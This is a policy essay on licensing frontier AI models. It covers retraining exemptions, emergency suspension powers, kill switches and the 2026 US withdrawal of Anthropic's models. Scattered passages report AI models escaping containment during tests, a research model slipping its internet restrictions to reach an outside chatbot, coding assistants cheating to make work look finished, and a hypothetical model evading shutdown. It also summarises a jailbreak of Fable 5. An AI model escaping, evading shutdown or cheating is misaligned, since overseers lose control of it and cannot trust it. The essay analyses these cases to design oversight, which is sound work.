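In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, an intensive-care monitor sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its plan lets the maker retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as it still detects nearly as many real emergencies as the original version. If the retrained model can also predict an emergency before it begins, the maker has to apply again before advertising this, because the plan includes no way to test predictions. In another example, a maker plans to retrain software that recommends ventilator settings, but cannot use the reference standard named in its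 plan. It has to apply again, even though the plan listed the change.

A frontier AI law would need a stricter version of the monitor rule. The monitor's new ability mainly matters to the FDA when the maker wants to sell the device for a new purpose. If retraining gave Heron the ability to break into power stations, that ability would be dangerous whether or not the developer advertised it, so the law should require a new application as soon as the developer finds it.

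Few makers of AI medical devices have used predetermined change control plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found them for 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) found 28 among 168 devices authorised in 2024 alone, or 16.7%. The teams probably counted differently, since both counts could be right only if 2023 and 2025 had just 15 plans between them.

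Of the 28 plans from 2024, 15 were for radiology devices, four for neurology and three for anaesthesiology. IntuitionLabs' *FDA PCCP Explained*, a vendor's guide to plans for all kinds of devices, lists retraining, adjusted decision thresholds and wider panels of genetic variants among the changes that plans have covered.

The low numbers are surprising because a plan can save a lot of time. Almarie and colleagues found a median wait of 162 days for devices authorised in 2024. Dabek and colleagues could not identify what was holding makers back. One likely reason is that a plan covers only changes the maker can foresee when it applies. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* notes that makers of innovative AI devices often cannot foresee what changes they will need to make. That would be a bigger obstacle for frontier models, which change faster and have more uses.

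A plan can still allow a substantial change. Fibresolve, a program that helps doctors diagnose a lung disease from chest scans, got FDA authorisation in 2024. Its maker, IMVARIA, later added a second model with a different architecture that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and did not have to apply again. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), co-written by IMVARIA staff, compared both versions on the same 300 patients. The new version detected 44.6% of cases of the disease, up from 41.0%, and correctly ruled out 88.0% of other patients, up from 86.6%. Both gains were small enough to be chance, but the plan did not require an improvement. The new version had to meet the original device's targets for both measures, and IMVARIA had to show that it was not ten or more percentage points worse than the old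 version.

IMVARIA's change is close to the limit of what a plan should allow. According to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, a plan is not "blanket permission" for autonomous learning, new uses or unrestricted replacement of the model. IMVARIA kept the old model as part of the new version and as a fallback for patients with missing data, which makes the change easier to defend than a complete replacement.

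### What a plan for a frontier model would need

Medical plans mostly set a minimum score, because the FDA wants to stop devices from getting worse. A plan for a frontier model would also need a maximum, to stop a dangerous ability from growing. Suppose the regulator lets Heron's developer retrain the model as long as each new version takes over no more than two extra mock networks. If the developer compares each version with the one before, three rounds of retraining could take Heron from ten networks to 16 without breaking the rule. Comparing every version with the licensed one keeps the limit at 12. The FDA's monitor example uses the original version as the baseline for the same reason.

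Even a fixed limit would work badly with only 20 networks. If the networks are equally hard and Heron's true success rate is 50%, an identical copy would score above 12 about 13% of the time by chance. A version whose true rate had risen to 65% would still score 12 or less about 40% of the time. A developer that failed could also retrain slightly and try again until a version passed by chance. The plan should therefore require a larger test and a record of every attempt.

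ControlAI proposes a simpler rule, automatic approval for applications with "no significant capability upgrades." Thousands of companies might adapt a popular model, and no regulator could study every adaptation. But determining whether an upgrade is significant requires the same capability tests that are missing elsewhere. A company that decides for itself has an obvious reason to find that little has changed. The proposal would let a board set thresholds, which would help where a reliable test exists.

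The EU's AI Act has a similar exemption. A provider of a high-risk system must have it assessed again after a "substantial modification", unless the provider defined and documented the change during the first assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the act does not specify how detailed the definition must be. A statement such as "We will retrain the model to improve its accuracy" might be enough, or the authorities might expect something like an FDA plan. Providers will need an answer before these duties, which have been postponed, take effect.

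### Places, people and purposes

An exemption for a context leaves the model unchanged and limits where, by whom or for what it may be used. Britain's 1986 law on animal experiments sets all three limits by making an experiment illegal unless the scientist, the project and the establishment each have a licence. An AI law could license a named team to study a dangerous model in a particular data centre with no internet connection. It could also let qualified security testers use a model whose hacking ability makes it too dangerous to release to the public.

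An inspector can check a building or a professional register more easily than a model's abilities, but limits on where a model is used and who can use it can fail. An employee may share a password, or a tester may move to another job and keep access. Models can also get out, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's did during tests. A licence for a sealed laboratory should therefore require someone to keep checking that it is still sealed.

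The EU AI Act exempts models built and used solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development on any model before it goes on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. These exemptions depend on a model's purpose and stage of development, both of which can change. If a university builds a model for research and then sells access to it, the exemption ends.

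Internal use is harder to classify. Heron can do some of its developer's AI research without help. The developer could call this research on the next model, or putting Heron into service for the company's own use, which the act also covers. The difference matters even more for a training licence, because training a frontier model is itself research and development. A general research exemption would remove most of what the licence was meant to control, so an exemption limited to small models or sealed laboratories would be safer.

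The act also requires member states to set up regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop and test AI systems for a limited time under an authority's supervision. A company that in good faith follows the authority's guidance and the plan they agreed on cannot be fined for breaching the act, though it remains liable for any harm to others. The authority can stop the tests if it finds serious risks that the company cannot reduce.

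Some companies may test high-risk systems in the real world without joining a sandbox. They need an approved plan, and a plan counts as approved if the authority doesn't respond within 30 days, unless national law provides otherwise. The tests can last six months and be extended once for another six, and the company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. That last condition is sensible for software that ranks job applicants, since an employer can reconsider a rejection, but it would exclude a test in which a model might publish instructions for making a virus.

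A3356 has a much broader exception for government work. Section 530 bans systems that manipulate people subliminally, autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, and several other kinds of system. Subsection 7 lets the secretary authorise a banned system after a public hearing if the state alone develops and uses it, or if the state provides "substantial, continuous oversight".

Such an exception is reasonable because a state might need to build a manipulative system to learn how to detect one. But the subsection sets no time limit and does not require the developer to keep the system in a secure place. "Substantial" oversight could mean an official at every test or a monthly video call. The hearing is also less of a safeguard than it sounds, because it must follow section 509, which the drafters wrote for cases against people accused of breaking the law. That section provides for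 witnesses and cross-examination but has no procedure for public comments.

### One model, four changes

Suppose Heron's developer now has a licence to run it as a chat assistant with no access to other systems. Over the next year it makes four changes:

- It fixes a fault in the surrounding software that cut off the ends of long answers.
- It fine-tunes Heron on 200,000 new conversations with customers.
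- It gives Heron a web browser and a tool for running programs.
- It lets customers set Heron a goal and leave it to work for three days, instead of approving each step.

The table shows whether the developer would need a new licence or a full review. The retraining plan is invented and modelled on the FDA's. It allows fine-tuning on customer conversations as long as Heron takes over no more than 12 mock networks.

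| Change | Licence for exact weights | New York's A3356 | Retraining plan | ControlAI's proposal | Licence for chat only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fix | No | No | No | No | No |
| Fine-tuning | Yes | Probably not | Not if it passes | Not without a significant gain | No |
| Browser and program tool | No | No, but it needs consent | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Unattended work | No | Probably | Yes | Unclear | Yes |

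The bug fix is easy to exempt, provided that the licence for exact weights does not also cover the surrounding software. The exemptions differ most on fine-tuning. Fine-tuning gives the weights a new hash, so a licence for exact weights no longer applies, even if the only effect is that Heron apologises less. New York's section 519 probably does not regulate the change, because the source code stays the same. A licence for chat also continues to apply, which is dangerous if Heron happens to learn something about viruses from the new data. The retraining plan handles fine-tuning best, because it lets the developer go ahead if the results stay within limits that the regulator has already considered.

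The browser and the program tool don't change Heron's weights, so the licence for those exact weights still applies, even though Heron can now act on the internet. In New York, the code that connects these tools would add new functions and count as an upgrade, which needs consent but not a new licence. Heron went from ten networks to 14 with improved tools, which suggests that new tools could bring a significant gain under ControlAI's proposal. The proposal would also let the regulator forbid a model to use outside networks if it thought the access unsafe, even if the developer had permitted it.

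Letting a system work unattended may require only a changed setting. Section 519 would not apply if the source code stayed the same, but section 510 extends the duty to apply for a licence to "expansions" of a system's intended uses, which seems to cover this change. Whether ControlAI's proposal would cover it depends on what "capability" means. Working unattended gave Heron no new knowledge, but it could hardly have made so much money in its simulated business if a person had had to approve each step. A regulator would be right to treat that as a capability gain, and the law should make this clear by defining capability as what the model can do with its tools and running time.

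No single exemption handles all four changes well. A licence that specified the weights, an approved retraining process and a permitted context would come closest. The developer would need to reapply only when it went outside one of these limits.

### When approved parts combine

Regulators who approve parts separately may miss what those parts can do together. A browser and a payment service might each be harmless, but if a developer connects both to Heron and lets it run for three days, Heron could rent computers and use them to attack a company. New York's certificates would not prevent this, because the state would check each tool's cybersecurity and not what Heron could do with it. Testing every combination is also impractical, because thirty certified tools can form 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three.

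An FDA plan must cover the combined effect of all its planned changes and any interactions between them, according to StarFish Medical, a consultancy. That works when one company controls every part, but AI tools come from many companies. American aviation law offers a better model for these tools. The Federal Aviation Administration approves many aircraft changes separately and normally leaves the installer to determine whether a change is compatible with others already made to the same aircraft.

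An AI law could likewise make whoever assembles a system responsible for testing the whole. For a hosted model, the developer can see which tools each customer connects and refuse risky combinations. This approach would work less well than it does for aircraft, whose mechanics have a maintenance log and a finite list of earlier changes, because a customer can connect a new tool to an AI in minutes. It would hardly work for open weights, since the developer never learns what people attach to them.

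### Whether exemptions favour incumbents

A company with a licence and an approved plan can improve its model every month, while a newcomer waits for its first approval. Writing a good plan also takes lawyers, test data and some idea of what the regulator wants, which established companies are more likely to have.

The FDA's experience only partly supports this objection. Eglovitch reports that Dabek and colleagues found the process generally accessible to makers with different levels of experience. But in figures from Almarie and colleagues, 17 of the 71 American devices authorised in 2024 had a plan (24%), compared with 11 of the 97 foreign ones (11%). American makers may know the agency better, though the numbers are small and the kinds of device may differ.

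The law on change plans for medical devices also protects newcomers. Most devices reach the American market because the maker shows that they are equivalent to one already on sale. If that older device has changed under a plan, the newcomer compares its own with the version the FDA originally reviewed, so it does not have to match improvements the agency has never examined. The FDA also recommends publishing a summary of each plan, which other companies can copy. An AI regulator could go further and publish standard plans that any licensed developer could adopt.

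An exemption for models already in use would favour incumbents most. The pause on new deployments in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would spare systems that were already public, so today's leading companies could keep selling theirs while newcomers could not enter the market. A fairer exemption would also cover any new model that was no more dangerous than those already on the market, whoever made it. The regulator would need good tests to apply this exemption, and a newcomer would have to pay for them before it had any customers.

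## Suspending, revoking and expiring licences

Evidence that a model is dangerous may arrive only after the regulator has licensed it. If the regulator can then withdraw the licence, it can reasonably grant one on weaker evidence of safety, which matters a great deal while the tests are poor.

### A provisional yes

Suppose a regulator puts the chance that Heron is dangerous at 5%. Heron brings its users $100 million of benefits a month for two years, until a better model replaces it. If it is dangerous, it also does $4 billion of damage a month, and the damage becomes obvious after three months. If the developer runs Heron on its own computers, the regulator can revoke the licence at that point and stop the damage. If the developer has published the weights, the damage continues for the full two years.

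| | Hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Expected benefit | $2.3 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Expected damage | $0.6 billion | $4.8 billion |
| Balance | +$1.7 billion | −$2.4 billion |

The regulator should therefore license hosted access and refuse publication, although the evidence about the model is the same in both cases.

The regulator also has to act quickly, because with these figures hosted access stops being worthwhile if withdrawal takes about a year. The calculation assumes that damage builds up gradually. If the danger is a single engineered pandemic, the first clear evidence may be the outbreak, and revoking the licence would then do very little good.

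Drug regulation shows how slow withdrawal can be. In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births, on condition that its maker ran a further trial. The results came in 2019 and showed no benefit. The agency proposed withdrawing approval in 2020, held a hearing in 2022 and withdrew it in April 2023. In 2022 Congress let the agency require such a trial to be under way before approval, and gave it a faster way to withdraw approval. An AI law could copy both changes.

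The regulator also needs someone to tell it when the evidence changes. The FRONTIER Act, now before the U.S. House of Representatives, would give a licensed assessor seven days to report that its favourable finding no longer holds, for instance because a model has developed a new ability.

### From a new condition to revocation

A regulator's mildest option is to change a licence's conditions. It might make Heron's developer remove the tool for running programs but let customers keep chatting. A suspension stops the activity for a time, usually while officials investigate. Revocation ends the licence, and the developer has to apply again.

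If licences have an end date, the regulator can also decline to renew one. This differs from revocation mainly in who has the burden of proof. Officials who want to revoke a licence normally have to show that something is wrong, while a developer who wants a renewal can be required to show that the model is still safe enough.

Running a model becomes illegal once its licence expires. But the licensing law itself may also expire, and then anyone can run a model without a licence.

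### New York's grounds and hearings

Licences under the New York Assembly's A3356 have no end date, but section 515 lists grounds for refusing to renew one. The same grounds apply to suspending or revoking a licence. They include missing a report, breaking any provision of the bill, knowingly connecting an uncertified outside system and failing to pay money the secretary of state lawfully demands.

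The secretary may also act on any fact that "clearly would have warranted" refusing the licence. This ground is a poor fit for new evidence about a model, because the bill bases refusals on the applicant's character and fitness. Suppose testers discover a year after approval that beginners can use Heron to grow a dangerous virus. The developer may still be honest and competent, so the secretary would probably have to rely on the bill's ethical code. The code requires AI systems to be safe and not to cause harm, but its terms are so general that the developer would have a good chance of winning in court. The department can add grounds by regulation, and it should start with newly discovered capabilities.

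The department must normally give at least 15 days' notice before a hearing. The licensee can bring a lawyer, call witnesses and cross-examine the state's. The department must show that its case is more likely than not to be right, though courtroom rules of evidence do not apply. A licensee who loses has 30 days to appeal in writing to the same department, and would have to go to court to get an independent judge.

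Section 515 also lets the secretary suspend a licence for up to 30 days without notice or a hearing, pending an investigation. There must be "good cause", or a substantial risk that the system will harm the public or that its code will spread beyond control. Thirty days is short for a technical investigation; the laboratory trial with beginners took nearly twice as long.

Section 502 weakens the protection that the 30-day limit gives licensees, because it also contains a second emergency power with no time limit. The department can suspend a licence if it finds that public health, safety or welfare "imperatively requires emergency action", as long as it promptly starts and decides revocation proceedings. This wording is almost unchanged from New York's general law on administrative procedure. Section 502 even allows immediate revocation when necessary to protect the public, though constitutional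 due process would require a prompt hearing afterwards.

### Emergency orders without a breach

Under ControlAI's May draft of the British superintelligence bill, ministers would order work to stop rather than withdraw a licence, because the draft does not create any licences. Section 26 would let the Home Secretary issue a suspension notice if they reasonably believe that someone has broken the act or is likely to. The Home Secretary must also believe that continuing the work creates a material risk of contributing to superintelligence. The notice would have to state how long it lasts, but the draft sets no maximum.

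The Home Secretary can give an emergency direction under section 29 even if no breach has occurred or is likely. The Home Secretary need only reasonably believe that a listed skill, such as hacking, has reached or is approaching a level that poses a material risk to national security, and that the direction is necessary. The direction can last six months, and the Home Secretary can renew it any number of times, after reviewing it and giving Parliament reasons.

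Although section 29 is the broader power, it has better safeguards. The Home Secretary must set out the evidence and consider whether a milder measure would do, while a suspension notice need only state its grounds. But the standard of proof is low. A minister could reasonably believe from Heron's network results that Heron was "approaching" a dangerous level. The developer could dispute what those results prove, but because the minister's belief only has to be reasonable, poor tests help the government here.

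The draft provides no appeal. A developer could ask the High Court for judicial review, but the judges would check whether the minister acted lawfully, rationally and fairly, and would not normally decide for themselves whether Heron was dangerous. Judicial review can succeed even in security cases. In *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2013), the UK Supreme Court quashed an order that shut an Iranian bank out of British markets over alleged links to nuclear proliferation, partly because the Treasury had not let the bank respond first.

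The FRONTIER Act sets a higher bar for its emergency orders. The Commerce Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary view that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. After the order is issued, the developer has ten days to request a hearing, at which the Secretary must show "adequate evidence". The Secretary then has 30 days to decide. The provisional order lapses after at most 45 days, which leaves five days to issue a final order if both use all their time.

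A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding based on the current facts. Every order must state the conditions for lifting it, so the developer knows what to fix. Before making a final order, the department must apply any test methods it has published that are relevant to the danger. If there are none, it can act without a technical assessment. This is sensible, because requiring one would make the least understood dangers the hardest to stop. These orders would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

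A second bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would let the government act only after something has gone wrong. The Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced it in July. The Secretary of Homeland Security must first determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. One kind of covered incident is unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage, and an order issued after that would come very late.

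Another kind of incident, loss of control, may be too easy to establish. It includes a model pursuing any goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which could cover a coding assistant that cheats to make its work look finished.

The definition excludes anything that happens in "structured testing". TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that lawmakers cited OpenAI's Hugging Face breach in support of the bill, but that breach began in a test of the models' hacking ability. A court would probably decide that the test ended when the models escaped, but the drafters could easily make this explicit in the bill.

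| Power | What the official must find | Longest period | Who can review it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, section 515 | Good cause, or a substantial risk of harm or escape | 30 days | The department, then state courts |
| New York, section 502 | An emergency that requires immediate action | No fixed limit | The department, then state courts |
| UK suspension notice | An actual or likely breach, and a material risk | Whatever the notice states | The High Court |
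| UK emergency direction | A skill at or near a dangerous level | Six months, renewable | The High Court |
| FRONTIER Act, provisional order | A preliminary view that the risk is imminent | 45 days | The Commerce Department |
| FRONTIER Act, final order | An imminent catastrophic risk | 90 days, renewable | A federal court in Washington |
| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident that has already happened | No fixed limit | Homeland Security, then a federal appeals court |

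None of the American orders pauses automatically when the developer challenges it. Under the Kill Switch Act, a developer has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails and the model stays off, which is the reverse of deemed approval.

### How quickly a company can stop a model

An order to stop a model is useless if the developer cannot stop it. The Kill Switch Act would require companies that offer AI as an online service to be able to cut off particular users, stop a model from producing output and shut it down completely. It would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, if the company earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. A3356 would require every licensee to be able to shut its system down safely "within a reasonable time".

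In November 2026 OpenAI announced that it could stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes the system, called Control Room. Each research job gets an identification number, and whenever the job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room that the number is still valid. To stop the job, OpenAI cancels the number, which does not depend on the job's own code. If Control Room breaks down, every request fails. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores recent permissions to cope with the number of requests.

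The new 35-second limit starts when Control Room receives the instruction to stop, which may be long after the problem began. In September an OpenAI research model found a gap in its internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, the monitoring system detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically and staff were confused about whether it should have. They shut it down manually about two and a half hours later.

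Control Room should prevent a repeat of that failure if the monitors notice the problem. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) points out that a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to catch than one that doesn't. Stopping a model does not undo what it has already done, such as leaving a program running on somebody else's computer. Control Room also covers only research. OpenAI has separate systems for taking down the models its customers use, so the 35-second figure does not show how fast OpenAI could obey an order to withdraw a public model.

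### Copies that nobody can recall

Under A3356, a system is "uncontained" when so many people have reproduced critical parts of its source code that controlling its use is practically impossible with existing technology.

The term "uncontained" describes the problem well, except that it refers to source code instead of weights, but it is hard to apply in time. A model is not uncontained when a developer first posts it online, because nobody has copied it yet. It may be uncontained a week later, but no official can say which download made it so. A single copy held by a criminal gang might never count, although it could do more harm than 10,000 copies on students' laptops. The 30-day suspension is more useful because it requires only a substantial risk that a system will become uncontained, so the secretary could act as soon as a developer announced a release.

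After a model is published, a regulator can still make copies harder to find. A3356 treats websites that host publicly available code as operators of that code, so the state could order them to take it down. A FRONTIER Act order would automatically cover fine-tuned, compressed and merged versions of a banned model, and later models trained substantially on its output. It would bind anyone who knew of the order and worked with the developer to get round it, but not someone in another country who downloaded Heron last year and has never spoken to the developer. The Kill Switch Act applies to companies that offer access through a hosted service or something similar, so it seems not to cover a company that only publishes weights.

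A better approach is to delay publishing the weights, because that step is irreversible. A regulator could first license Heron for six months of hosted use, and only then consider publication. In the example at the start of this section, the danger would show up before the weights were published. But six months of hosted use would not reveal everything, because people who have the weights can remove a model's refusals and spend years improving its tools. The regulator should therefore have testers remove the refusals and work on improving the tools during the trial period.

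### Customers who depend on the model

Withdrawing a model can also do harm. If hospitals use Heron to sort urgent cases, or a water company uses it to detect leaks, a sudden shutdown hurts people who did nothing wrong. TechRepublic notes that the Kill Switch Act raises this concern for business customers. The closest real case is the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026. The more a country relies on a model, the more reluctant officials will be to switch it off, even when they have good evidence against it.

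The Kill Switch Act deals with this better than the other bills. When writing the rules, the Secretary would have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the model down, disabling one ability, or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary would also have to consider whether a step could disrupt critical infrastructure. A company that received an order would have to tell its users how the order might affect them. For Heron, disabling the tool that runs programs would stop most hacking and barely affect the hospitals' service.

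An earlier version is a good fallback only if it doesn't have the same fault. Heron's predecessor gained control of seven networks, compared with Heron's ten, so switching back would do little to address a concern about hacking. Customers with critical systems would need a model from another company, or staff who could manage without one. Since the financial crisis of 2008, American law has required the largest banks to plan for their own orderly failure. A licence for a widely used model could likewise require a tested plan for withdrawing the model.

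### Laws that expire

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it, which forces them to reconsider it. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, the House discussion draft of June 2026, had a three-year limit. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* mentions this limit only for the block on state laws about developing models. Broadband Breakfast reported that the transparency and audit duties would also expire after three years. Linking the block to the duties makes sense, because companies that wanted to keep the block would have had a reason to support renewing their own duties.

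The FRONTIER Act kept most of the duties and a narrower block on state laws, but it dropped the three-year limit on both. Instead, officials would review the rules for safety plans every year and the thresholds for coverage every two years. They could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so a review could release developers from the law but not extend it to smaller ones that had become dangerous.

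Sunset clauses have a mixed record in other fields. In 2001 Congress set 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act to expire after about four years, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. It repeatedly extended the other two, and in 2015 it used their expiry to end the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. The deadline gave critics an opportunity to challenge the programme, using details that Edward Snowden had leaked. Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020 required the House of Commons to vote every six months on keeping its temporary powers. The first debate lasted 90 minutes, and members could only accept or reject the powers as a whole.

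Reviews have worked better when the reviewers had the staff and a reason to do them properly. Since 1977, a Texas commission has studied each state agency before its expiry date, and the state has abolished or merged about 90 agencies. Many other states passed similar laws, but about a dozen later repealed or suspended them, partly because the reviews took so much time and money.

The FDA's power to charge drug companies fees expires every five years, and the agency depends on the money, so Congress has to renew it. At the 2007 renewal, three years after Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx because it caused heart attacks, Congress also gave the agency new powers to order safety studies of drugs already approved. But expiry also gives drug companies a regular chance to bargain with their regulator, because the FDA negotiates each renewal with the industry first.

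If METR's trend continued, models' time horizons would also double ten times in three years, growing about 1,000-fold. If Congress then failed to agree on a renewal, the licensing requirement would disappear just as models had become far more capable. Making the requirement permanent and letting the tests expire would be safer. A pass mark might lapse after a year unless the regulator confirmed that it still worked. If it lapsed, developers would need individual decisions until the regulator confirmed it. Similarly, the FRONTIER Act requires the government to revoke private assessors' licences if technology makes their methods obsolete.

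### What investors need to know

Investors will put less money into a model if an official can revoke its licence at any moment. American nuclear reactors get licences for up to 40 years, partly because they take decades to repay their cost. Frontier models go out of date much sooner, so a licence of one or two years could cover most of a model's commercial life. The data centres last longer, but their owners can use them to run other models.

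A fixed term gives investors a known period and the regulator a regular chance to reconsider. This can fail if renewal applications pile up. Under American federal law, a licence for a continuing activity normally stays in force while the agency considers a renewal application filed on time, and New York has a similar rule. An overloaded AI regulator would therefore extend old licences by being slow. Congress could limit any such extension to, say, 60 days.

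A licence can also state in advance what will happen if the evidence gets worse. An invented condition for Heron might read:

> If any competent tester shows that the model can take over more than 15 of the 20 test networks, the licensee must within 24 hours restrict the program tool to customers it has vetted. If the result exceeds 17, the licensee must disable the tool until the regulator decides otherwise.

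Heron's best result so far is 14, so an investor can see how close it is to a restriction and what the restriction would cost. The developer could also start vetting customers early. But conditions like this work only for dangers that somebody can test, so a regulator would still need an emergency power for the rest.

Nuclear law limits a regulator's freedom to change the terms of a licence it has already granted. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission must normally show that a new requirement for a licensed reactor would substantially improve safety and justify its cost, unless the requirement is needed for adequate protection of the public. An AI regulator could follow the same rule. It could tighten any licence to prevent mass casualties, but would have to justify the cost of new conditions aimed at ordinary fraud.

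## Approval without a licensing statute in the United States in 2026

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two of its models, although Congress had not required approval for frontier models and an executive order signed ten days earlier had disclaimed any such requirement. Officials had begun intervening about six weeks before the withdrawal, when they privately objected to one company's plans.

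### Mythos and the order that Trump called off

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in early April and let only selected companies use it, because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Pentagon had already labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after Anthropic raised concerns about the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. But officials also wanted to use Mythos, and Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) described talks about using it inside the federal government.

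At the end of April, Anthropic planned to give roughly 70 companies and organisations access to Mythos, and the White House told the company that it disagreed. The government was objecting as a customer as much as a regulator. Lowenkron and Anderson report in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House* that officials worried Anthropic did not have enough computing power to serve these users without affecting the government's own use of the model.

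By early May the White House was considering an executive order on vetting new models. Some officials wanted the government to see models before release but have no power to block them. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that AI companies cooperated partly to avoid harsher measures. The Commerce Department also signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

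Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May, but the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand. He feared that the order "could have been a blocker", according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (2026). David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had called that morning and reportedly passed on a concern that voluntary review could turn into licensing.

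The draft order would have given the government access to models for up to 90 days before release. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, cite a recent three-month period in which companies released six models. At that rate, officials would have had about six models to study at any time if each review took the full 90 days, or two if each took 30. Frazier and Rozenshtein defended the order anyway, arguing that without it the government would still get access to models, but through back channels and on terms that changed from case to case.

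### How Executive Order 14409 works

SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Trump signed a revised order on 2 June that cut the 90 days to 30. An executive order instructs federal agencies and can't impose duties on a company unless a statute already allows them. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability and design a voluntary framework for reviewing models.

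Suppose the developer of Heron, the invented model, wants to release it to a few partners on 1 October. It can ask the government whether Heron is a "covered frontier model". Officials assess Heron's hacking ability against the benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency decides whether it crosses a classified threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access from 1 September and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will use Heron first. The order gives nobody the power to stop the release.

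The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, and it does not limit how long the public must wait after that. News reports often describe the 30 days instead as a review before public release.

The benchmark also has a narrower purpose than a licensing test. A high score brings a model into the programme, but the order does not define what makes a model safe enough to release. Heron's advice on viruses and its evasion of shutdown orders would not affect its score.

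Section 3(c) provides that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This limit applies only to section 3. Section 5(a) preserves every power that agencies already had under other laws, and the Commerce Department soon used one of them.

### Eighteen days in June

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of security partners. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards against misuse. At 5:21pm that Friday, the company received a government directive to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it cut off access for everyone.

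The government did not publish the directive. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies its most likely basis as the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department had often sent such letters to chipmakers dealing with China, but Just Security calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. American export law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export.

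Export control therefore worked as a deployment licence largely because Anthropic had not already verified its users' nationality. A company that had done so could have kept serving Americans. The directive also matched the danger poorly, because it would have let an American criminal keep using Fable while shutting out a Canadian hospital's security team.

The letter did not detail the government's concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the evidence as a narrow "jailbreak" (a way around a model's safeguards) that essentially consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. Amazon's researchers had found the method. Schneider (2026), in *Emergency Pod*, mentions a phone call from Amazon's chief executive as another apparent trigger.

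Anthropic then tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many less capable models could find them too. Amazon had also got Fable to write code showing how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the government published no competing evidence. If Anthropic was right, withdrawing Fable removed little that an attacker could not get elsewhere.

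The company nevertheless trained a new classifier, a smaller program that spots and blocks dangerous requests. It stopped Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless programming work. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Access returned the next day.

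The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* links the decision to Anthropic's security commitments. The company promised designated officials early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, computing power for government tests, and prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks. A licensing authority might have imposed similar conditions, although Anthropic presented its commitments as partly a continuation of earlier work.

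### OpenAI waits, and the framework stays private

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it began with a small group of partners and shared their names with officials. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes an Axios report that on 8 July the administration gave the "green light" for a broad launch. The model became public the next day, 13 days after its limited release. Later that month, Google said it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

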